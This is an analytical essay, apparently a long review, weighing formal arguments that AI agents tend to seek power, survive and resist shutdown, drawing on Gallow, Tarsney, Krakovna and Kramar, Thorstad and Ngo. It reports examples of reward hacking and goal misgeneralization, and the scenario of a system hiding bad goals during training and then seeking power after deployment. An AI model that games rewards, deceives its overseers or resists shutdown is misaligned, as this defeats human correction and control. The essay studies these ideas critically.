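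This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who claims only that agents are *likely* to pursue his subgoals. But Gallow also proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either act to the other. Reflecting each value of any desire function about μ turns a world that was 2 better than average into one that is 2 worse. The reflected function is just as likely as the original, and it reverses Sia's preference. So if Sia has only two acts and makes no further choices afterwards, neither act can pass the 1/*n* test, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

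With three or more acts, the result depends on how much detail a world includes. For example, a machine might have one button for each possible prize and another that gives a prize at random. An agent that cares only about prizes can never do better with the random button than with the button for its favourite prize, but an agent that likes surprises can. Gallow calls a decision "grand world" if different acts always lead to different worlds, so that Sia can care about which act it took or what happened along the way, and "small world" otherwise.

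He argues that real decisions are grand-world ones. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might have to pause its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. We can't estimate how likely it is to do this if our model assumes it wouldn't mind the interruption. In a grand-world decision, each of the *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

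### Leaving less to chance

The first bias that Gallow finds is towards acts with predictable consequences. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while another could lead to any of ten worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of the second act is an average of ten random values, so it will probably be close to μ. The expected utility of the first is a single random value, which is more likely to be very high or very low. Sia picks whichever act has the highest expected utility, and an act with more extreme values will more often have the highest, as well as the lowest.

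To calculate the size of this effect, Gallow further assumes that the value of every world comes from the same bell curve. The spread in an act's expected utility is then proportional to

‖*P*‖ = √(Σ *P*(*W*)²),

where *P*(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to the world *W*. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and about 0.32 for an act that could lead to any of ten worlds with equal probability. If Sia can choose the certain act or either of two acts of the ten-world kind, the certain act has about a 43% chance of being best, and the others have about 28% each. In one of Gallow's own illustrations, the chances for three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

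The effect can never make an act more likely than not to be chosen in a one-off decision. To be the best option, an act has to beat every alternative, and it has only a 50% chance of beating any particular one.

This bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks that becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it will choose once it is more intelligent. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, its survival may also make the future less predictable. The bias also doesn't clearly favour eliminating humans, even if a world without them would be more predictable. Sia would have to consider the consequences of the attempt, which may depend heavily on how people respond and so be hard to predict.

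### Keeping desires and keeping options open

Most real plans involve several choices, and Sia might approach them in either of two ways. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first step accordingly. For example, someone who wants one biscuit but knows she will finish the packet once she opens it might sensibly leave it closed, whereas if she were resolute, she could open it and stop after one.

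Gallow uses a game in which Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes and Sia knows what they are. The first prize has a 20% chance of being Sia's favourite, so there is an 80% chance that Sia waits on the first day. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of the first two prizes to the other, but waiting lets it get whichever of the other four it likes best. Gallow concludes that, all else equal, both resolute and sophisticated agents are biased towards acts that allow more choices later.

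The bias towards keeping one's desires works in a similar way. Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will lead it to choose *a*. Three worlds could result: Sia keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If we draw the value of each world independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so Sia will keep its desires two-thirds of the time. This is because keeping them lets Sia choose between two of the worlds by its present desires, while changing them leads to only one.

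This calculation assumes that Sia judges all three worlds by its present desires, an assumption that Southan, Ward and Semler question. The calculation also depends on the example. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, but he can't say how many, because he hasn't assigned probabilities to the decisions Sia might face.

Gallow found a bias against changing one's desires, which isn't necessarily a bias toward staying alive. In an online discussion of his draft, a reader asked whether keeping one's desires requires staying alive. Gallow replied that an agent that dies hasn't kept its desires, but hasn't changed them either. The bias could still lead Sia to resist if people wanted to shut it down in order to give it new desires.

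### Why Sia might play Russian roulette

An agent biased towards having more choices won't necessarily protect its life, even though it can't choose anything once it is dead. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and certainly keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again.

If Sia can play at most twice, it has three plans: take the safe option at once, play once and then stop, or play twice. Two of the three start with a round of roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it will play with a probability of 67%. The bias against leaving things to chance lowers this only slightly, to about 64% if we draw a separate value from the same bell curve for each of the five ways the game can end. A longer game would add more plans that start with roulette.

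Few real agents would play this game, because they aren't indifferent on average between living and dying. Under Gallow's assumptions, we have no such information about Sia's desires. His example shows that an option can *allow* more choices without *guaranteeing* them, and that a bias towards options that allow more choices can work against survival.

For the same reason, the bias doesn't show that Sia will get rid of people. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but Gallow points out that other agents also force us to make decisions, so Sia might face fewer choices in a world without them. Thorstad draws on this point in his objection to the power-seeking theorems.

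Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, we couldn't conclude that extermination was at all likely. He concludes that the three biases he identifies may give some reason to worry, but that they don't make catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligent agent.

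### Whole plans and first moves

One critic in the discussion of Gallow's draft argues that most agents with random desires and a long future would start by gaining technology and resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow replies that there are two competing biases. If improving technology gives Sia more choices, more plans will begin that way, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger. He has proved that a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

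The critic then objects that this 50/50 result only compares two complete plans, such as a million small changes to the world, and one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either one, but the relevant question is how many of the *best* plans begin by improving technology, and the answer could be nearly all of them. The critic also suggests a case in which neither of Gallow's biases applies, because the outcome of every plan is certain and the improvement doesn't change the number of available actions.

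A simple version shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a machine starts at 0 on a line and can move one step left or right, ending at −1 or 1. If it first upgrades its motor, it will move ten steps instead, ending at −10 or 10. How often it upgrades depends on how we draw its desires:

| How the machine values positions | Chance that it upgrades |
|---|---|
| We draw a separate random value for each of the four end points | 50% |
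| Value rises steadily in one direction, and either direction is equally likely | 100% |
| It wants to be as close as possible to a target, drawn evenly from between −10 and 10 | 45% |

In the second row, the machine is still equally likely to prefer either of any two end points. For example, it prefers 10 to 1 if value rises to the right, and 1 to 10 if value rises to the left. But it always upgrades, so the critic is right that the 50/50 result is compatible with strong convergence.

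That row breaks Gallow's third condition, since we can infer a lot about how much the machine likes other positions from how much it likes one. Two other commenters in the discussion object to this condition because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. They have a good point, since an agent that likes having a million paperclips will probably also like having a million and one. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards technology may therefore partly reflect his assumption that Sia's desires have no such pattern. But the third row also has a pattern, and there the machine upgrades slightly less than half the time, because upgrading would often carry it past its target. To make a prediction, we therefore need to know what the pattern is, not just that similar worlds have similar values.

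If the upgraded machine could still take single steps at any time, and the upgrade took no time or energy, then upgrading could only help it. Tarsney's formal results begin with cases like this.

### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney represents a decision as a tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. Each strategy for the whole tree gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome. An agent's situation determines which lotteries it can choose.

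He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped around, much as in Turner's theorems.
- It is *regular*. However small a range of utilities we specify for each outcome, there is some chance that the agent's utilities fall within those ranges.
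- It is *almost surely non-uniform*. There is zero probability that the agent values every outcome equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. But because of his symmetry condition, we still can't expect an agent's utilities for two outcomes to be especially close just because the outcomes are similar. His conditions therefore exclude the machine whose values rise steadily along the line.

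Tarsney then considers an agent that has to choose between two situations, one of which ranks above the other by some measure, such as power. The measure represents a convergent goal in one of three grades:

- **Weak.** A random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one.
- **Strict.** A random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.
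- **Absolute.** A random agent chooses the higher-ranked situation with probability 1.

In each case this has to be true for *every* distribution that meets his three conditions. He wants to assume only that we don't know the agent's goals, and choosing any particular distribution would mean assuming more.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He makes this precise in four ways.

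| Measure of power | When situation X gives more power than situation Y | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the range that X offers, leaving room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we swap some outcomes for others | Weak |
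| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we swap some outcomes for others | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose an agent can get outcome 1 or 2 in situation Y, and outcome 1, 2 or 3 in situation X. If no two outcomes have equal utility for it, there is a 1/3 chance that it likes outcome 3 best and so chooses X. Otherwise it can get its favourite in either situation, and Tarsney assumes that it picks at random. It therefore chooses X with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. This is more than 1/2 but less than 1, so the convergence is strict but not absolute.

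To illustrate interiority, suppose that Y gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while X lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and gives the other two 1/4 each. If the agent's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth 0.625. X is better for any agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes, because the agent can move probability to its favourite.

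Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial might seem to apply here. Tarsney agrees that these first two results are fairly elementary, but gives two reasons to find them interesting. One is that an agent might take risks to gain power. If X gives more power than Y in the sense of interiority, every agent with a non-uniform utility function will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to get X. If X gives more power in the sense of inclusion, some agents will accept such a risk and others won't.

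The other reason is that the results seem to cover several items on the usual lists. A dead agent can't influence anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could have obtained the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as many options. Free information can't remove options, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may even expand an agent's options in every direction, although Tarsney says this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

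All these examples assume the agent gives nothing up. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options. He compares them to theorems about free information or infinitely repeated games, which can be informative even though nobody has perfectly free information or plays a game forever. The comparison is fair if the trade-offs are small, but a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's goals may not be able to tell whether they are.

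### An extra choice that attracts nobody

Permuted inclusion would apply to many more decisions, because the two situations don't have to offer the same outcomes. An agent with two lotteries to choose from naturally seems to have more power than an agent with one, whatever the outcomes are. But Tarsney shows that having more power in this sense doesn't always make a situation more attractive to random agents.

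In his example, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives it one fixed lottery, and going down lets it choose between two:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the "up" lottery becomes the first "down" lottery. Going down therefore offers a copy of everything going up offers, plus an extra lottery.

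Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ be the agent's utilities for the three outcomes. All three lotteries give outcome 3 the same probability, so *u*₃ doesn't affect the choice. The expected utility of going up is (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/6 higher than that of the first "down" lottery and (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/3 higher than that of the second. Both differences are positive exactly when *u*₁ > *u*₂, so the agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. By symmetry, the two preferences are equally likely.

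The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway. For an agent with utilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, going up is worth about 0.53, the first "down" lottery about 0.63, and the second about 0.73. The second lottery doubles this agent's gain from going down rather than up, from 0.10 to 0.20. An agent with utilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 still goes up, because both "down" lotteries are worse for it. More options can thus increase how much some agents gain without changing how many choose the more powerful situation.

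Permuted interiority avoids this problem because it leaves room for improvement in every direction. Some agents slightly prefer Y to a copy of Y with its outcomes swapped, but choose X because it improves on the copy by more than Y does. Tarsney proves that there are always enough of these agents to make X strictly more likely to be chosen than Y.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

These four measures leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no measure can correctly rank every pair. He does so by describing two situations that no measure could rank correctly for every distribution of goals.

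Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving a 1/9 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the others. Which situation is better depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please:

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
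|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 1/4, or 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to be sure of avoiding the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent has only one outcome worth aiming for and gains little from eliminating one of the others.

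A distribution that almost always produces easy-to-please agents can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one and other utility functions have a tiny probability. So can a distribution that almost always produces hard-to-please agents. A random agent from the first distribution will nearly always choose to eliminate an outcome, while one from the second will nearly always choose to make an outcome more likely. A measure that ranks either situation higher will therefore be wrong for one of the distributions. A measure that ranks them equally will be wrong for both, since neither distribution makes the two choices equally likely.

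The proof is compatible with agents behaving predictably. If we knew that an agent was hard to please, we could predict its choice without knowing which outcome it wanted. But we would then be relying on information about its goals, which the convergence thesis was supposed to make unnecessary. Grace complained that nobody had said how to weight an AI's possible goals. Tarsney shows that the weighting can matter, because for some choices, different weightings that all treat the outcomes alike can lead to opposite predictions.

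### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get whatever it likes best, so no expected-utility maximiser can do better in any other situation. The easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent therefore both value it as highly as possible. Nobody will ever have absolute power, but the value of a situation changes gradually as its lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

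How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose our two agents currently face an equal chance of each of the ten outcomes, which is worth 0.9 to the easy-to-please agent and 0.1 to the hard-to-please one. Each can bid for absolute power, which is worth 1 if the bid succeeds and 0 if it fails. By Shulman's inequality, the hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 10%, while the easy-to-please agent needs a chance above 90%. If the chance is 95%, we can predict that both will try without knowing which kind of agent we have, but if it is 50%, we need to know, because only the hard-to-please agent should try.

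Tarsney concludes that convergence will be more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have to deal with others and seeking power usually means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Even in the first case, he makes an exception for agents that already expect to do very well without power or would have to give up a great deal to get it.

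An agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without taking power from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People can't all have such power once they want different things and insist on getting them, because one person can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly competitive in such cases, but he leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

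### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Gallow reports no general bias towards survival, while Tarsney says his results partly vindicate survival as a convergent goal. Some of this difference comes from how they describe outcomes. Tarsney supposes that a living agent that does nothing can get the same lottery as a dead one. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, being dead and being alive but idle are different worlds, and Sia might care which one it is in. This means no situation can include everything that an alternative offers, so neither inclusion nor interiority ever applies.

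Whether we count two outcomes as the same affects the predictions less than one might expect. Suppose an AI can shut down, stay on and do nothing, or stay on and work, and we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same distribution. If shutting down and doing nothing count as the same outcome, half of agents will prefer to work and will stay on. The other half will prefer not to work and won't mind whether they stay on, so they will do so half the time, for a total of 75%. If all three outcomes are different, two of them involve staying on, so the total is 67%. Gallow's bias towards more choices and Tarsney's preference for power both favour survival here.

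Gallow finds that Sia will probably risk its life in Russian roulette. Tarsney's measures are consistent with this because they don't rank the two options. The safe option guarantees an outcome that Sia can't guarantee by playing, and playing offers a range of lotteries that the safe option doesn't. Tarsney compares being alive with being dead when he defends survival, while Gallow asks whether Sia will choose an act that protects its life, which also depends on what else that act rules out. This is the earlier distinction between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue.

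Gallow and Tarsney also use the word "power" differently. The bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later is close to what Tarsney calls power, but Gallow doesn't think it is power in any intuitive sense. He adds that a longer menu isn't always better, since it takes more time to consider and other people may resent an agent that has one. Tarsney's agents lose nothing by deliberating, and his model could represent resentment only as a worse set of lotteries somewhere in the tree.

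Tarsney and Gallow still disagree about how much we can learn about real decisions from the idealised cases. Tarsney thinks that resources such as money and computing power may come close enough to expanding an agent's options in every direction for his results to be a useful approximation. Gallow thinks we have to look at the particular decision, including what Sia would have to give up and how people would react. Neither estimates how often real decisions resemble the idealised ones.

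Tarsney doesn't estimate how strong the preference for power is either. He says a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so the exact figure may not matter much. He would be more interested in how likely such an agent would be to seek power when it was unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. Calculating that would require a good reason to choose a particular distribution of utility functions and an estimate of what the agent would be risking.

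## Whether the agents we build resemble the agents in the argument

Gallow and Tarsney draw an agent's goals at random so that they can assume as little as possible about the agent. Engineers, by contrast, choose the training data, tasks and rewards, and they discard systems that behave badly in tests. The set of agents and situations that a claim about "most agents" covers is called its reference class. A forecast needs a reference class of agents that people will build, rather than the conceivable agents that the theorems cover.

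Narrowing the class of agents can weaken the case for Bostrom's thesis because, as Tarsney points out, a result that rests on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment gives the thesis only limited support.

### An imperfect copy of human values

Grace suggested that an agent created "noisily from human values" might want resources only if it could get them by certain means. How reassuring this is depends on how the noise affects those values. Suppose ten human values each count against stealing, and each has a 95% chance of surviving the copying, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough to prevent a theft, the agent will almost certainly not steal, since the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten are needed, the chance that they all survive is only about 60%. The errors probably aren't independent, because one flaw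 in the training data can distort many values at once.

Bales and colleagues advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are most likely to have. They make the same criticism of Gallow, who also samples from all possible desires. If there are strong reasons to think that real AI goals will be more or less arbitrary, they would like someone to state those reasons more clearly.

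In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel says he no longer finds the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling, although he still considers AI safety a high priority. He objects that even if the classic arguments show that most possible agents of a certain kind would behave terribly, this only weakly suggests that people will build one that does.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defends a similar view in the discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. His opponent compares AI to a many-sided die that you know is loaded. If you first think only one symbol is bad and then learn that all but one are bad, the opponent argues, you should become much more worried, even though you know the symbols aren't equally likely. Ngo replies that the process of building something picks out a small part of the possibilities.

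Suppose the die has twenty faces and nineteen are bad. If you have no idea which way it is loaded, a 95% chance of a bad result is a reasonable estimate. But if a competent person loaded it to land on the good face nine times out of ten, the chance of a bad result is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the die had a thousand bad faces. Ngo and his opponent disagree about how much we know about the loading.

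Ngo starts from the observation that people usually build things that do what they want. His opponent says one could just as well start from invasive species, which displace the species already there, or from new technologies, which usually have unintended side effects. The opponent calls this exchange "reference class tennis". He also thinks the argument from possible goals was useful when many people believed that a clever AI would automatically be good, or would harm people only if it hated them. Ngo agrees that the argument refuted those people, but says it didn't show that catastrophe was the default outcome.

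### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Turner and colleagues count the ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so we need a reason to care about the reshuffled ones. He thinks the most natural reason is that the agent could easily have had them. If most reshufflings would make an AI resist shutdown, an AI that accepts shutdown does so by luck, and slightly different training might have made it resist.

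Thorstad tests this reasoning on himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. He allows that some humans may have had such values, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have been one of them.

Thorstad doesn't become more likely to rob anyone when he thinks of more crimes he could commit, even though a crime is then best in a larger share of the possible value assignments. Suppose he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. With ninety-nine possible crimes, a crime would have the highest value in 99% of the assignments.

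The example shows that a share of permutations isn't a probability, but it doesn't establish the probability for an AI. We are confident about Thorstad partly because we have met many people with roughly his upbringing, and very few of them rob old ladies. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent agents. Thorstad argues that such an agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, the agent could understand why people consider shutting down better and still not care.

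### How training can go wrong

A flaw in training might also give an AI values that its designers didn't want. In reward misspecification, the designers accidentally reward something undesirable. Bales and colleagues describe a case in which designers wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points over and over, instead of winning the race. In one of Thorstad's examples, designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

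Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the rewards are right. Designers can't train an agent on every situation it might face, so it may learn a goal that works well in training and badly elsewhere. One agent that had to collect apples and avoid monster attacks learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped so fast in new environments that it destroyed the forest.

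Thorstad accepts that both problems will occur to some degree, and that they may escape notice, since advanced systems are hard to interpret and a misaligned one might have reason to hide its goals. But he doubts that they will be severe enough to make an agent disempower humanity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and so gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad thinks this would be a serious worry if designers had to write an AI's goals as simple formulas, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need them in that form.

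Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He makes a similar argument about misgeneralization. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but it started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks a system that has learned from text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to do this.

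GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. A system that understood people well but had bad goals could give the same answers. The next section covers what models do when they can act.

The goals in these examples don't look like random draws from all possible goals, since the keys, the shields and the trees were all closely connected with something the designers rewarded. This supports Thorstad's complaint about permutations. But a capable agent that pursues a goal without limit can still do a lot of damage even if the goal is close to the intended one, and the tree-cutting agent did this on a small scale.

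### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Krakovna and Kramar try to do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) by ruling out goals that conflict with the agent's training. They keep only the reward functions that make the trained agent's action the best one in every state it visited during training, and call these the training-compatible goal set.

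Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The theorem is about an agent that has arrived in a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else. Krakovna and Kramar assume the following:

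- The agent has learned a goal, which a reward function can represent.
- Training selects this goal at random from the training-compatible set, and every goal in the set is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- The agent can't reach any of the states it visited in training from the new state.
- Shutting down leads to a final state, and the agent collects the reward for that state only once.
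- The agent is patient enough to care about at least one state that it can reach and keep revisiting.

"Patient enough" means that the agent's discounted visits to such a state add up to more than 1. If the agent arrives on its tenth step and stays there, the total is γ⁹ / (1 − γ), which is about 3.9 for a discount rate of 0.9 but only 0.004 for a rate of 0.5.

The proof uses Turner and Tadepalli's result about agents that we can retarget. If a goal makes shutting down the best action, it must reward the shutdown state more than any state the agent could profitably keep revisiting, or the agent would go there instead. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of those other states makes staying on better. The new goal still fits the training, because the agent saw neither state in training. If there are *n* states to swap with, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts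 that favour staying on. The agent will therefore avoid shutdown for at least *n* / (*n* + 1) of the goals, which is 90% if *n* is 9 and 99% if *n* is 99.

Whether the agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on the assumption that it collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5, and the agent can instead go straight to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying in that state is worth 10, so the agent avoids shutdown even though the shutdown reward is five times as large. In Turner and colleagues' model, the shutdown reward repeats forever and would be worth 50, so the agent would shut down. Their version seems better for an agent that wants a lasting result, such as its operators remaining in control, because the result can continue after the agent has stopped. The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters,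 because an agent that lost a point at every step would rather shut down.

The assumption that the new state is cut off from the old ones matters even more. Training restricts only the rewards of states the agent visited, so in the new situation the agent's goal is as random as it was in the original theorems. Although Krakovna and Kramar take training into account, they apply their theorem only where training makes no difference to the agent's goal.

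Turner criticised the result on similar grounds in an online discussion. He described an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. Most reward functions that fit this training have nothing to do with cheese or corners in new mazes. When researchers tested the agent with the cheese elsewhere, it tended to go to the top right, and searched for cheese more strongly once there. Turner had predicted roughly this by supposing that an agent's motives develop around obvious features of the situations where it earned rewards. He regrets the thousands of hours he spent on his own power-seeking theorems, because he thinks their language of reward functions makes people worse at reasoning about real trained systems.

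Krakovna agreed that the assumption about goals is strong, and said she hadn't meant the result to apply to language models. But she thought we might be able to predict power-seeking even if we can't predict an agent's goal. She expects the motives Turner describes to lead to some power-seeking as well, because power tends to go with many of the things that earn rewards. She may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The paper lists nearly all of its assumptions as ones that later work should relax or check.

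### Agents that aren't trying to maximise anything

An AI might also make decisions differently from the agents in the argument. Omohundro thought advanced systems would maximise expected utility because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. Harris, summarising a paper by Adam Bales, divides this reasoning into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

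His case against the second claim concerns the usual proof, which makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences. Philosophers have shown how to exploit agents that violate any of these assumptions except continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. If its preferences satisfy continuity, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough. An agent that violates continuity might refuse any chance of C. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance, and also to avoid a chance of one in a billion. This may be unwise, but nobody has shown how to trade such an agent into a guaranteed loss. An AI that would accept no risk of killing someone would be like this, although it might not be able to do much.

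Even if an AI does maximise expected utility, we may not learn much from this, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Ngo points out. Bales concludes that asking what sort of goals an advanced AI will develop is sometimes more useful than building a formal model of its decisions.

*Against Instrumental Convergence*, an online essay, goes further and argues that most possible minds have no goals in the relevant sense. If we searched at random for a mind that could run a paperclip factory, we would probably find one that ran it well enough to pass our test and did nothing more. The essay gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. If a random change during training had made AlphaZero try to get more computing power, the change wouldn't have helped it win its practice games, so training would probably have removed it.

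Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that working backwards from a desired result to the steps that lead to it is extremely useful, so most competent programs will probably do something like it, whether or not they have an explicit utility function. A program that can do this may find that power would make many more outcomes achievable. Another said that nobody can judge claims about a "random" program until someone specifies how to select it. This is the same as Grace's complaint about weighting, and it applies equally to claims that AI will be safe and claims that it will be dangerous.

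Ngo's own view lies between these. He thinks an agent will seek dangerous amounts of influence only if its goals are large enough in scale to benefit from it and the agent keeps pursuing useful subgoals even when they lead to extremes. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives. Most people never consider this, partly because of the cost and partly because they think of the task as getting a coffee rather than maximising the probability of having one. An AI might think about all its tasks the way people think about this one.

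Training an AI to achieve a goal may not determine how it will pursue that goal. Suppose we reward a system whenever it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training. It might learn to solve maths problems by any means possible, or just by thinking about them. Bostrom's stories about machines that turn the planet into computers assume the system has learned to use any means.

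Ngo's opponent in the discussion about the loaded die replies that people have tried hard to describe a safe, limited goal for a superintelligence and failed. Even "place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" goes wrong once someone spells out the details. Ngo answers that this shows only that nobody can write the goal as a simple utility function, and that he himself can put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. His opponent suggests that this may be because Ngo shares other people's values. If Ngo woke up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet, and some very stupid aliens ordered him to put a berry on a plate, his opponent argues, he would probably overpower them and try to rescue his friends on Earth.

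The robot story shows that a limited instruction doesn't limit an agent that already has larger goals. But Ngo would have larger goals in the story because he has a lifetime of attachments to people on Earth. To predict that an AI would behave the same way, we need a reason to think it will care about something beyond its tasks.

### Why training might produce ambitious goals

In online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think current methods can give a superintelligence an enormously wide variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape, but that its instrumental goals would be more predictable. They imagine an AI that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which would be best served by leaving humans alive, happy and free.

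The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable. If an AI has a hundred goals, and each independently has a 1% chance of being impossible to satisfy fully, there is a 63% chance that it has at least one such goal and can always use more resources. But if each goal also has a 1% chance of being a wish to leave people alone, there is a 63% chance that the AI has at least one of those too. What an AI with both kinds of goal would do depends on how strong each one is. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably think that a wish to leave people alone is much less likely than 1%, or that training would distort it, and Thorstad disagrees with them about this.

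*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) describes how training could strengthen bad goals. Suppose a system has a large-scale goal that its supervisors wouldn't want, and it predicts that they will penalise misbehaviour. It therefore behaves well during training, and the high rewards it earns reinforce the goal that led it to do so. After deployment, it may detect that its situation has changed and start seeking power openly.

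This would explain why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals, but not where the bad goal came from, since the same rewards would also reinforce a sincere wish to help. The argument also requires the system to understand its situation and plan ahead before training has settled its goals, because a system that learned to be helpful first would have no bad goal to hide.

Competition could favour ambitious systems even if few designs were ambitious to begin with. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that an AI may become superintelligent only if its goals are ambitious enough to make it seek control of significant resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ambitious systems start with 5% of all computing power and double their holdings every year, while the other systems' holdings stay the same. After five years, the ambitious systems have about 63% of all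 computing power. The amount each system controls therefore matters more than the number of ambitious designs.

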